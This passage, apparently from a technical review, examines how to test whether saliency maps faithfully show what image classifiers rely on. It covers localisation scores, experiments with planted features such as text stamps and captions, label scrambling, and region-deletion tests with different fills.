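The score also depends on where annotators draw an object's boundary. When Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the maps for many sinks, they found high saliency just above the sink, where the tap usually is. The dataset's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. If they had, the same maps would have scored higher.

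A faithful map can score poorly even when the model relies only on the object. D-RISE highlighted the Apple logo on a laptop, and cats' faces more than their bodies. If the detector relies only on the logo, a faithful map has very low recall and IoU against an outline of the whole laptop, but its pointing score and precision are unaffected.

Brain scans may be a medical example of a model using context. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' data, two types of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, take up similar shares of the image (3.9 and 4.7 per cent). Yet the median lift of their method was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling. The classifier may use that swelling, which lies outside the radiologists' outline. If it does, a faithful map should score lower on gliomas. The researchers did not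 test this hypothesis by altering the tissue.

They also found that LayerCAM had the best pointing score of the eight existing methods on these scans, at 30.7 per cent. But after they randomised the layer that makes the final classification, LayerCAM's maps still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals. Most of what earned LayerCAM its score therefore did not depend on how the network classified the scan.

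Training can also raise localisation scores without making the maps more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier so that flipping or cropping an image would change its Grad-CAM map in the same way. The pointing score rose from 27 per cent with ordinary training to 36 per cent, and the energy share rose from 11 to 18 per cent. On three faithfulness tests that remove or restore parts of the image, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

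The localisation scores do not establish that the new classifier relies more on tumours, because earlier research had shown that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the scan. Both versions of the classifier were over 94 per cent accurate on pituitary tumours, while less than 6 per cent of the saliency fell on them. Akter and colleagues do not claim to know whether the classifier uses the rest of the scan, and they recommend reporting localisation and faithfulness separately.

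How strongly a highlighted region indicates reliance depends on two rates. Let $h$ be the probability that the map highlights a region the model relies on, and $g$ the probability that it highlights a region the model ignores. A highlight multiplies the odds of reliance by $h/g$. If $h$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 4.5. If $g$ is 0.8, because the method tends to highlight any prominent object, they rise by a factor of only about 1.1. Experimenters can't estimate either rate from localisation scores on ordinary photographs, because they don't know which regions the model relies on. To estimate the rates, they need models whose relied-on regions are known.

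### What the scores are good for

Once an analyst has established that a model relies on a region, localisation scores become a fair way to compare saliency methods. Suppose that painting over the stripe lowers the ambulance score sharply in 50 photographs. A map that leaves the stripe dark in those photographs has missed a region the model relies on. However, a map that also highlights the emergency lights isn't necessarily wrong, because the classifier may rely on both. Energy share, precision and IoU all penalise the extra highlights, so a better test is whether the stripe is brighter on the map than other regions of the same size.

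The scores can also help analysts choose which images to inspect. An analyst with 300 photographs can sort them by energy share and inspect the 20 with the least saliency on the vehicle. Some will have poor maps, but others may show a road sign or a watermark that the classifier has learned to use. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest the same approach for medical scans, where saliency far from any plausible region would prompt a doctor to review the case. In the chest X-ray study, IoU tended to be lower when the classifier was less confident, though the correlation was weak (0.29). Screening will not catch a classifier that uses the watermark if the map highlights the vehicle anyway.

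Finally, localisation scores measure how well maps agree with people, which is useful when, for example, a designer wants to know whether users will find a heatmap convincing. Petsiuk and colleagues showed crowd workers maps from two detectors for 242 objects that both had identified correctly. The workers preferred the more accurate detector's map 50.2 per cent of the time and the less accurate detector's map 27.4 per cent of the time. Such preferences are judgements of plausibility, and an overlap score between maps and human regions can help predict them without a new survey for every saliency method.

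## Testing the method on models with planted features

Experimenters test how often saliency maps highlight the features a model relies on by building models that rely on a known feature. They make the feature correlate with the class in the training images, either by adding it or by selecting images that already have it. Then they train a classifier, confirm that it learned the feature, and check whether the maps and tables show it.

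A classifier can be accurate without using the planted feature if something else in the images also predicts the class. High accuracy on images that contain the feature is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. It is better to remove the feature and measure how far accuracy falls, or to scramble the labels so that only the planted feature can predict them.

### Stamps on photographs of pedestrians

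Soilis added text stamps to his pedestrian photographs and trained a gender classifier on each of four versions. He designed each version to require a different kind of column in the presence table.

| Version | Female images | Male images | Leading features, with Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or time | date | date and time | hour 0.93, minute 0.93 |
| Stamp colour | white date | yellow date | yellow-year 0.96, yellow 0.94, white 0.83 |
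| City name | half: date; half: date, time and city | half: date and time; half: date and city | city AND NOT hour 0.46, city AND hour 0.45 |
| Coloured stamps | half: white date; half: yellow date and time | half: yellow date; half: white date and time | yellow-hour 0.60, yellow-minute 0.60, white-minute 0.53 |

All four classifiers labelled at least 98.98 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 76 per cent for the classifier trained without stamps. This large improvement is good evidence that they used the stamps. An annotator then examined the heatmaps for 200 test images from each version.

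In the city version, neither the time nor the city name predicts the class by itself, because each appears on half the images in each class. An image with a city name is in the female class if it also has a time, and in the male class if it doesn't. The coloured stamps follow the same pattern, with colour in place of the city name.

The lower V values for these two versions do not mean that the method did worse. Even with perfect maps and annotation, a combination found on half the images of one class and none of the other has a V of only

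$$\frac{0.5}{2\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.58$$

"City AND hour" therefore reached nearly four fifths of the highest expected value. "Yellow-hour" slightly exceeded that value, which can happen because a random sample of 200 images rarely splits exactly in half.

Balayn and colleagues report the same V values in the published paper but describe the experiments differently. They give 300 annotated images per task instead of 200, and they cite accuracy on the training images as evidence that the classifiers learned the stamps. Test accuracy is better evidence, since a large network can memorise its training images. They also state that hour and minute went with the female class, but their own definition of the dataset puts the time on the male images, as the thesis does.

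### The missing dates

Soilis expected the date stamps on the female images to show up in the results of the date-or-time version. The closest match was "day", which ranked 39th with a V of 0.24. The maps for female images often left the stamp dark and seemed to highlight where the time appears in male images. Soilis concluded that the classifier had learned to check whether a time was present.

That would be a sensible strategy. Every image in this version has a date, so the date doesn't help identify the class, and a faithful map could well not highlight it. The low score means that the maps didn't recover what Soilis planted on the female images, but it doesn't clearly show that the maps are wrong about the model.

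The "day" column may be associated with the wrong class. "Minute AND day" had a V of 0.63, and only male images show minutes. If the classes were equal in size, the annotator must have marked both in about 57 per cent of male images. If the annotator also rarely marked the day without the minute in male images, a V of 0.24 for "day" implies that they marked the day in only about 33 per cent of female images. An analyst would then read the date as a sign of "male", although Soilis had planted the plain date as the female stamp.

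Soilis then added NOT columns, and "NOT hour" and "NOT minute" both scored 0.93, which he presents as capturing the missing time. But a NOT column always has the same V as its original, so these scores only repeat the results for "hour" and "minute". The saliency on the empty spot is better evidence that the classifier used the absence of a time. The table cannot include that saliency because the annotator sees no object there to name.

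Uneven highlighting also explains why "city AND day" had a V of 0.45 in the city version. Half the images in each class show both a city name and a day, so complete annotation would give a V close to zero. The maps must have highlighted the two together much more often in one class. Soilis counts this feature among those that capture the planted pattern, although its presence in an image does not distinguish the classes.

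Balayn and colleagues write that the few possibly irrelevant features in the output always scored below 0.2, but the full results in the thesis contradict this. "Shirt" scored 0.62 in the colour version, and hair length scored between 0.24 and 0.30 in the colour and date-or-time versions. Shirts may have picked up saliency from text printed next to them, but hair is harder to explain this way. The classifiers may still have used hair length for some images, or the maps may highlight hair whether or not the classifiers use it.

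### The control that is missing

The stamp experiments can reveal a saliency map that misses a feature the classifier relies on, but not one that highlights features the classifier ignores. If the maps had highlighted all text, "hour" would have appeared in every male image and no female one in the date-or-time version, giving a V of 1. "Yellow" would have scored about 1 in the colour version, and "city AND hour" about 0.58. A program that finds text without any access to the classifier would therefore have matched or beaten SmoothGrad on these features.

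The experiment lacks a control classifier that ignores the stamps. Soilis's original gender classifier, which was trained on images without stamps, could have served as one. Suppose it labelled 76 per cent of both men and women correctly on the stamped images, and that the maps highlighted all text. "Hour" would then appear in 76 per cent of the images it labelled male and 24 per cent of those it labelled female. The V would be 0.52, far above Soilis's cut-off of 0.2, even though the stamps had no effect on the output. With faithful maps, the V would be close to zero. Comparing the two classifiers' tables would show how much of the 0.93 came from the maps and how much from the way Soilis placed the stamps.

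### Front views, back views and fish

Soilis also planted a feature without editing any pictures. He kept only men photographed from the front and women photographed from behind, and trained a classifier that was right on 90.46 per cent of test images. In a sample of 300, the leading features were "hair" for women (0.71) and "neck" for men (0.61), with "cheek" at 0.48. The original classifier's leading features had all concerned hair length or colour.

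The change fits the planted difference, but that difference is less precise than a stamp. A classifier could tell front from back by the face, the neckline or the hair, and Soilis could not know which it used. Cheeks are visible only from the front, so maps that highlighted heads in general would also have linked "cheek" to men.

The fish experiment uses backgrounds already present in the ImageNet photographs rather than a strictly planted feature. Sharks appear in the sea, lobsters on plates, and tench in anglers' hands. Soilis trained Inception-V3 further on these three classes alone, expecting it to depend more on the backgrounds. The resulting model's accuracy was 97.56 per cent, and "blue-water", "green" and "beige" entered the top ten features with V values of about 0.70.

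Balayn and colleagues' results for the original network include "water" at 0.60 and "white-plate" at 0.31, although they report that such background features were not relevant before the extra training. Afterwards, "water" scored 0.70 and "plate" 0.35, so the change was much smaller than their description suggests. The new classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether it relies on plates either, because it could identify lobsters equally well by their claws. The researchers would have needed photographs of lobsters away from plates to test this.

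They repeated the extra training with ambulances and moving vans. "Light" became the leading feature, with a V of 0.61, replacing "stripe", which had led with 0.50. The road, the clearest background feature on the list, scored only 0.32. If the maps are faithful, the extra training seems to have shifted the model's attention more to another part of the ambulance than to its surroundings.

### SmoothGrad, LRP and LIME

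Soilis also used planted features to choose his saliency method. He made three more versions of the pedestrian dataset by changing only the female images. He added a grey square to the bottom right corner in the first version, added a grey line across the top in the second, and converted the images to greyscale in the third. The classifiers exceeded 99.84 per cent accuracy on all three. He then compared heatmaps from SmoothGrad, LRP and LIME by eye. LIME divides a picture into segments, hides different sets of them, and fits a simple model to the resulting scores.

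All three methods highlighted the square and the line to some extent. Soilis found LRP's maps noisy and thought their mixture of positive and negative values would complicate annotation. LIME selected relevant segments but did not show which pixels within them mattered more, and its output changed a lot with its settings. He chose SmoothGrad because its maps were cleaner and more stable, and showed degrees of importance.

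These are good reasons for choosing a map that people have to annotate, but most of them are about convenience. Soilis did not measure how much saliency fell on the square or the line, so the comparison cannot show which method was most faithful. The greyscale test could not have failed, because Soilis counted it as a success if the methods highlighted black, grey and white pixels, and a greyscale picture contains no others.

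### Captions that a network may ignore

In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from saliency maps which feature a network uses. They wrote captions at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. To find out what each network had learned, they tested it on photographs without captions.

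When classifying cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even when the caption had always been correct during training. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture. A network can therefore make little use of a planted feature that predicts the class perfectly. An experimenter who measured only accuracy on captioned images would have missed this.

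The researchers then showed maps from two of the networks to 50 crowd workers. One network had been trained with captions that were always correct, the other with captions that were always random. Each worker saw sets of four photographs with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad maps, and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales. The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one saliency method led people to the correct answer, the other did not.

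SEFA might do better than these workers because it combines hundreds of maps and compares classes. But when an analyst compares a small caption with a large picture, the result could still depend on whether they use the mean saliency or the sum.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested a number that is almost the same as box saliency. They cut out objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appears in every scene, so neither predicts the other. The researchers trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked what each relied on by removing parts of the pictures:

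| Test images | Object network's accuracy | Scene network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 10 per cent. The object network needs the object to classify images accurately, and the scene network is slightly more accurate without it. Yang and Kim rescaled each saliency map to between 0 and 1 and averaged the values inside the object's outline. They then subtracted the scene network's average from the object network's. The larger the difference, the better the maps reflect how much more the object network relies on the object.

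Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM had the largest difference between the two networks, followed by SmoothGrad. Guided Backpropagation gave similar values for both. The dog is the same and in the same place for both networks, a control that the stamp experiments lack.

The researchers also varied how useful the dog was. They trained ten scene networks, increasing the number of scene classes with a dog in every image from one for the first network to ten for the last. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. When every class had dogs, removing the dog reduced accuracy only from 95 to 93 per cent. The dog's saliency in Grad-CAM maps fell as this loss of accuracy shrank, but it changed much less in maps from the other methods. A difference in box saliency between two models can therefore greatly understate the difference in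 how much they rely on what is in the box.

The saliency methods ranked differently when compared within one network. Yang and Kim measured the saliency of the same patch of a scene with and without a pasted object. Because the scene network relies less on the object than on the scenery it covers, the patch should be less salient when the object is there. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave this result most often. But the plain gradient was poor at distinguishing the two networks, so analysts may need one saliency method for comparing models and another for avoiding false alarms.

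In the hardest test, the researchers adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until it had almost no effect on any class score. In one example, the scores moved by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. Adding this dog should barely have changed the patch's mean saliency, yet most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the patch much higher saliency in over 80 per cent of images. Integrated Gradients clearly highlighted the dog, which a human annotator would also have boxed and labelled. The method may have done so because it multiplies gradients by pixel values.

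### Scrambling the labels

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, show that knowing which feature was planted is not enough to judge a saliency map. They examined an earlier benchmark in which dogs always appeared against one type of background and birds against another. A model trained on those images could be highly accurate using the animal alone, the background alone, or both. A map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been right, although the benchmark's creators had assumed that a faithful map should highlight only the background.

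They avoid this problem by scrambling the labels before planting the feature. With two classes, each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise receives the other one. The experimenters then add the planted feature according to the new label. A classifier that ignores it has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1 - r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, nothing in the original picture predicts the new label, so the accuracy limit for a classifier that ignores the planted feature is 50 per cent. On a test set of 200 images, the chance of guessing at least 95 per cent of the labels correctly is less than one in $10^{43}$, so a classifier that accurate must be using the planted feature.

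Soilis could have done the same by assigning each pedestrian's label with a coin toss before adding the stamp. Hair length would then have been useless to the classifier. If it had still scored 0.30, the cause would have been the maps, the annotator or chance, not a sensible second source of information.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species with fully scrambled labels. They planted watermarks, blur, noise, or changes in brightness or hue within part of each picture. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, and nearly all of their saliency should have fallen in the altered region. They measured how much of it did with the energy share, calculated from absolute values.

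The best of the five saliency methods was SHAP, which estimates what each part of a picture adds to the output when combined with different sets of other parts. On average, it put 69 per cent of the saliency in regions that covered 40 per cent of the picture, which is better than chance but left almost a third of the saliency where there was nothing useful. The other methods, including SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, did worse, and performance depended heavily on what the researchers had planted.

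The share of saliency also tracked growing reliance poorly. As a network's accuracy rose during training, it had to depend more on the planted feature, but the share increased clearly and consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. Making the features easier to see did not reliably help either, again except for SHAP on watermarks. An analyst who has found bold stripes with heatmaps would have little reason to expect the same success with faint ones.

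The methods often detected a watermark's presence more easily than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a network may predict one class when it detects the watermark and the other by default when it doesn't. They therefore count the watermark's location as relevant in both classes, even in images without the watermark. If one class has a mark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, the relevant region in every image consists of both places.

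The same rule would fix SEFA's test of dates and times. A program could copy the outline of the time from the male images to the same place in the female ones, so no annotator would have to name anything there. Averaging the saliency inside that outline would test Soilis's observation that the maps highlighted the empty spot. The method requires a fixed location, so it would work for a time stamp but not for emergency lights, which may be anywhere in the picture.

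Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone interprets a real model. Developers train models that must use a known feature, then apply the planned saliency method to see whether it finds that feature. For SEFA, a full dry run would also include the annotation and the statistics, since an error at any stage can hide a feature the model uses or make it seem to use one it doesn't.

### Features that matter in combination

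One feature of an image may determine which other feature a classifier relies on. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) reproduces this in simple pictures. Its framework, SMERF, draws a letter A or B, a large box and a small box in white on a black background. Their positions are random, and any of them may be missing. In one task, the letter determines the class when the small box is present, and the large box does when it is absent. The researchers train a network and check that it is almost perfectly accurate for every combination of objects. Because the pictures vary one object at a time, the researchers can confirm which objects affect the network's answer.

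They tested ten leading saliency methods on seven such rules, and counted a map as successful if more than half its saliency fell on the objects that mattered. When one object determined the class, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and an older method called DeconvNet did not. When the rule involved several objects, every method's average fell, and many maps put more saliency on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so its maps did not show which rule the network followed.

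These failures are consistent with SEFA's success on city names and coloured stamps, which also work in combination, because a presence table can recover a combination even from maps that highlight everything. If the maps mark every city name and every time, the table still shows that the two together go with "female". SEFA can therefore succeed as long as the maps don't leave out the relevant features.

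That works as long as the irrelevant objects are unrelated to the class, as they are in SMERF. On ambulances, stripes, lights and lettering tend to appear together, so maps that highlighted everything would link all of them to the class. The planted tests are therefore easier for SEFA than ordinary photographs, where relevant and irrelevant features can occur together.

Saliency methods do worse on busier images. In SMERF, saliency moved from relevant to irrelevant objects as the images contained more objects, although the rule stayed the same. When Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score was far below one half, even for rules with a single object. They treat the results on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit on how well the methods can do on real photographs.

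Later studies have only partly closed this gap. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen tested PatternLocal in 2025 on images that still contained simple planted shapes. Kuturin and colleagues used shop photographs with realistic AI edits in 2026, but knowing where a tool altered a picture does not establish that the detector relied on the alteration.

### Finding a feature nobody has named

In all these tests, the person judging the maps knows what to look for, but someone investigating a real classifier usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on planted signals, then tested whether explanations would reveal a signal the user didn't know about. They tested saliency-type methods, concept-based methods such as TCAV, and methods that rank training examples by their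 influence. None was effective when the signal was unknown, and results were especially poor for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

Blur would be particularly difficult for SEFA because it has no obvious boundary to draw a box around. Even if the map highlighted the right area, an annotator would probably write "road" or "trees", and the table would then link the class to an object instead of its sharpness.

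Adebayo and colleagues also found that saliency-type methods could indicate that a model depended on a planted signal when it didn't. SEFA's test cannot detect this kind of error because it uses only models that do depend on the planted signal.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals, and it proposes a common way to score different types of explanation on this task. The two positions are partly compatible, because explanations from two models can differ measurably even when a person cannot name the cause from one model's explanations, which are all that an analyst with a single classifier has.

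SEFA's annotators already knew about the stamps, so the V of 0.93 partly measures how well an informed person can find a known feature. A fairer test would use outside annotators and two classifiers, one trained to rely on the stamp and the other trained on the same pictures with stamps assigned at random. The annotators would see both classifiers' maps shuffled together, without knowing about the stamps. Their counts would give the two rates needed to judge a highlight: how often they marked the stamp when the classifier relied on it, and how often they marked it when the classifier did not.

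## Testing reliance by altering the annotated region

An analyst can directly measure how much a finished classifier relies on a feature by editing that feature in photographs, running the classifier again and seeing how much its output changes. This works even though the analyst can no longer plant features in the training images. If annotators have already outlined the feature, the analyst knows where to edit.

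### The procedure

For each photograph with a stripe, the analyst replaces the pixels inside the stripe's outline, leaves all the others alone and records the new ambulance score. They then return to the original photograph and make the same kind of edit in several control regions, which have the stripe's size and shape but lie elsewhere. If $x_A$ is the photograph with the stripe altered and $x_{B_k}$ is the photograph with control region $k$ altered, the drop beyond the controls is

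$$D = \big[S_c(x) - S_c(x_A)\big] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[S_c(x) - S_c(x_{B_k})\big] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_c(x_{B_k}) - S_c(x_A)$$

The original score cancels out, so $D$ is how much lower the score is after altering the stripe than after altering a similar piece of something else. If altering the stripe lowers the score by 1.9 and altering the controls lowers it by 0.3 on average, $D$ is 1.6.

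It is best to use the score before the network converts it to a probability, as Kuturin and colleagues do, because the probability can stay close to 1 even when the score falls a lot. The analyst should also record the moving-van score, because the choice between the two classes depends on the difference between their scores.

The test needs photographs that the classifier assigns to the class being studied. An earlier version of Kuturin and colleagues' detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and removing the regions that saliency maps highlighted had no measurable advantage over removing random ones. To learn what makes a classifier label a photograph "ambulance", an analyst should therefore start with photographs that it labels "ambulance".

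Repeated scenes can make the results look more certain than they are. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 test cases from only 217 scenes, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes instead of single photographs. Five pictures of the same ambulance should likewise count as one observation.

### Choosing the control regions

*AnswerMap* (2026) shows how much the choice of control matters. It concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The method divides an image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model one row or column at a time and asks whether the target is there. This produces a map of 64 cells, where each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column.

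To test the map, the researchers greyed out the eight cells with the highest values, an eighth of the picture, and repeated questions that the model had answered correctly. They compared the result with that of greying out eight random cells. The questions came from two public collections, TextVQA (text in photographs) and GQA (objects and how they relate).

| Cells removed | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
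|---|---|---|
| Eight highest on the map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Eight at random | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Eight at random, avoiding every map's region | 3.3% | 2.7% |

The random cells sometimes covered the relevant text, which probably explains why they changed more answers than cells chosen to avoid it. Control regions should therefore not overlap any annotated feature. But if they all fall on empty sky, the comparison becomes too easy, so some should lie on plain parts of the vehicle.

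The controls should also come from the same photographs as the feature. In another test, researchers removed random cells from pictures in which the model had said a named object was present. This changed 1.4 per cent of the answers when the object was there and 11.2 per cent when it was not. Answers with little support in the picture seem to change easily after any edit, so a control averaged over the whole dataset would be too low for them.

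The model gave the same answer to some questions, roughly one in nine judging from the reported percentages, even with the whole image removed. Greying out the map's cells still changed 22.0 per cent of these answers, compared with 2.4 per cent for random cells. This is probably because covering half a word leaves letters that the model reads as a different word, in which case the edit adds misleading evidence.

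*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a gap nearly as large as the one on TextVQA, with the same kind of control. Masking the regions its model attended to lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 per cent, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it to 77.7 per cent. Both studies used the map to choose what to remove. To test reliance on a named feature, the analyst has to remove the region a person outlined, whether or not the map highlights it.

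### What to put in the box

Every replacement leaves something behind or adds something new.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it may leave or add |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | Colour and texture | A grey shape with the feature's outline |
| Blur | Fine detail | The feature's general colour and brightness |
| Noise | Fine detail, if the noise is strong | A grainy texture, and the feature itself if the noise is weak |
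| Inpainting by an image generator | The whole feature, if it works | Whatever the generator paints there, and changes outside the outline |
| Pixels from another photograph | The whole feature | Seams, different lighting, and a new feature |

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call this problem introduced evidence. In their example, a classifier might take a patch of plain green for grass and raise the score of animals that often appear on grass. They also point out that blur removes little from pictures with few sharp details, such as seashores. A broad orange panel likewise stays orange when blurred.

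Filling the stripe's exact outline with flat grey leaves its shape visible, but using the colour of the surrounding door hides it. Covering the stripe with a loose rectangle also hides its shape, but removes part of the door too.

All these edits can produce images unlike anything in the training data, and this is their most serious problem. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has probably never processed an ambulance with a grey rectangle on its side, so its score may fall because of the rectangle rather than the missing stripe. The control regions correct for this only if the rectangle is equally disruptive everywhere, which it may not be, since a grey patch may look like a shadow on the road but like a window on the door.

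Training a new classifier on edited images would make the edits familiar to it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that removes highly salient parts of images and retrains the classifier. Several saliency methods did about as badly on it as random rankings. However, a retrained classifier may learn to use the lights once the stripes are gone. Its accuracy then shows what information the edited images still contain, not what the original classifier used.

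Inpainting produces the images closest to ordinary photographs, but the generator fills the region based on the rest of the picture. On an ambulance, it may well replace a removed stripe with another one, so someone has to check the results. Generators can also alter the rest of the image, as one tool did in Kuturin and colleagues' photographs. The analyst can prevent this by copying only the outlined pixels from the generated picture back into the original, though this may leave a visible seam.

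Replacing a feature with another can test whether a classifier relies on a specific property, such as colour. If the ambulance score falls when a plain panel replaces an orange stripe, but not when a blue stripe replaces it, the classifier relies on the stripe but not on its colour. Moayeri and colleagues show examples of such swaps made with RIVAL10's attribute outlines, but they measure only the effect of greying attributes out.

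No single replacement is safe, so it makes sense to use at least two with different weaknesses. When Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to produce saliency masks, they similarly filled the removed area with a heavy blur half the time and a random colour plus noise the other half, so that the network could not adapt to either. A drop that appears with both a blurred fill and a matching door panel is much less likely to come from the fill.

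### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers who test saliency maps usually remove pixels in order of saliency rather than by named region. In a deletion test, they start with the whole picture, replace the most salient pixels first and record the model's confidence after each step. In an insertion test, they start with an empty or blurred picture and restore the most salient pixels first. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* credits Petsiuk and colleagues with popularizing these tests.

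The usual score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels changed, which is the average confidence over the whole process. A good map should give a low area for deletion and a high one for insertion. Since photographs start with different confidence levels, *FRInGe* (2026) rescales each curve. If $c_s$ is the confidence after step $s$, $p_{\text{orig}}$ the confidence for the original and $p_{\text{blur}}$ the confidence for a fully blurred copy, the rescaled value is

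$$\tilde{c}_s = \frac{c_s - p_{\text{blur}}}{p_{\text{orig}} - p_{\text{blur}}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The limit discards some information, because confidence sometimes rises above its original value when a misleading part of the picture disappears.

These curves test how well a map ranks pixels, but not whether the model relies on a particular feature. The first 5 per cent of pixels may include half the stripe, one emergency light and some road, and the area under the curve combines their effects. Two classifiers could have the same low deletion area even if one relies on stripes and the other on lights. If the map ranks the stripe low, the test removes it only after much of the vehicle has gone, when removing it may no longer make a difference.

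Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, use the deletion and insertion curves to examine whether their classifier used the signer's hand or the background. Over 200 images, removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave a deletion area of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random order. The insertion areas were 0.888 for Grad-CAM's order and 0.605 for random order. In the eight photographs shown, the maps peak on the fingers, even against brightly coloured lockers. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the predictions follow the hand.

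That is likely, but the evidence is indirect. The curves show that the pixels Grad-CAM ranks highly matter, and the examples suggest that they are on the hand. Outlining the hands, replacing them and then replacing background regions of the same size would test the claim directly. The researchers' results also suggest that the network uses more than the fingers. Maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fitted the fingers more tightly but did worse on deletion, at 0.110. When the researchers kept only what each map highlighted, confidence fell by an average of 97 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 54 per cent for Grad-CAM. They suggest that the network uses evidence from the whole hand and that the tighter maps leave some of it out.

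### How the fill changes the verdict

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* repeated a deletion test on breast MRI scans, using four ways of removing patches. The model was a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to let each patch draw on information from the others. Three of the methods replaced patches with black, white, or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocked patches inside the network so that no others could draw on them. HiResCAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are both related to Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout was designed for transformers. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

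| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's advantage is 0.176. The black and white values lay ten standard deviations from the average, outside the range of any test scan. Black patches seem to have disrupted the model so badly that their location hardly mattered. All the areas in the black-patch column are close to a third, about what one would expect from a three-class model whose output no longer depends on the scan.

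Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in every column, but their confidence intervals overlap throughout, so the order between them is uncertain. The figures suggest that the replacement mainly affected how well the test could distinguish a good map from a random one. This is a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The model was right for only 57 per cent of the 116 test scans, so the results may differ for a more accurate model.

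A region test could fail in the same way. If an analyst blacked out a lesion and then a control region, and both edits ruined the prediction, $D$ would be close to zero even if the model relied on the lesion. A large drop from editing the controls is therefore a reason to change the fill, not to conclude that the feature doesn't matter. Attention masking is a good alternative for transformers, but it removes whole patches, so masking a thin stripe would also remove part of the door. It can't be used on convolutional networks like Soilis's Inception-V3, which have no attention between patches.

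In some images, an extreme value is the natural fill. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) studies maps of defects on silicon wafers, in which zero already marks places where there is nothing. Filling with zeros gave a small transformer called ViT-Tiny a deletion area of 0.221 and an apparent advantage over other kinds of network. With blur, its deletion area was 0.693 and it was one of the two weakest networks. Blurring a wafer map spreads each defect over its neighbours instead of removing it. The paper recommends reporting the fill as part of the test.

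### Noise in the foreground and background

Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10's outlines to find out whether classifiers depend more on the object or on its surroundings. For an image $x$ with an object mask $m$, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, they drew random noise $n$ and made two copies:

$$\tilde{x}_{fg} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad \tilde{x}_{bg} = \text{clip}\big(x + n \odot (1 - m)\big)$$

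The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and clipping keeps the values within the normal range. They used seven noise levels and repeated each edit ten times on about 5,000 test images. If $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$ are a model's accuracies with noise on the foreground and on the background, and $\bar{a}$ is their average, its relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

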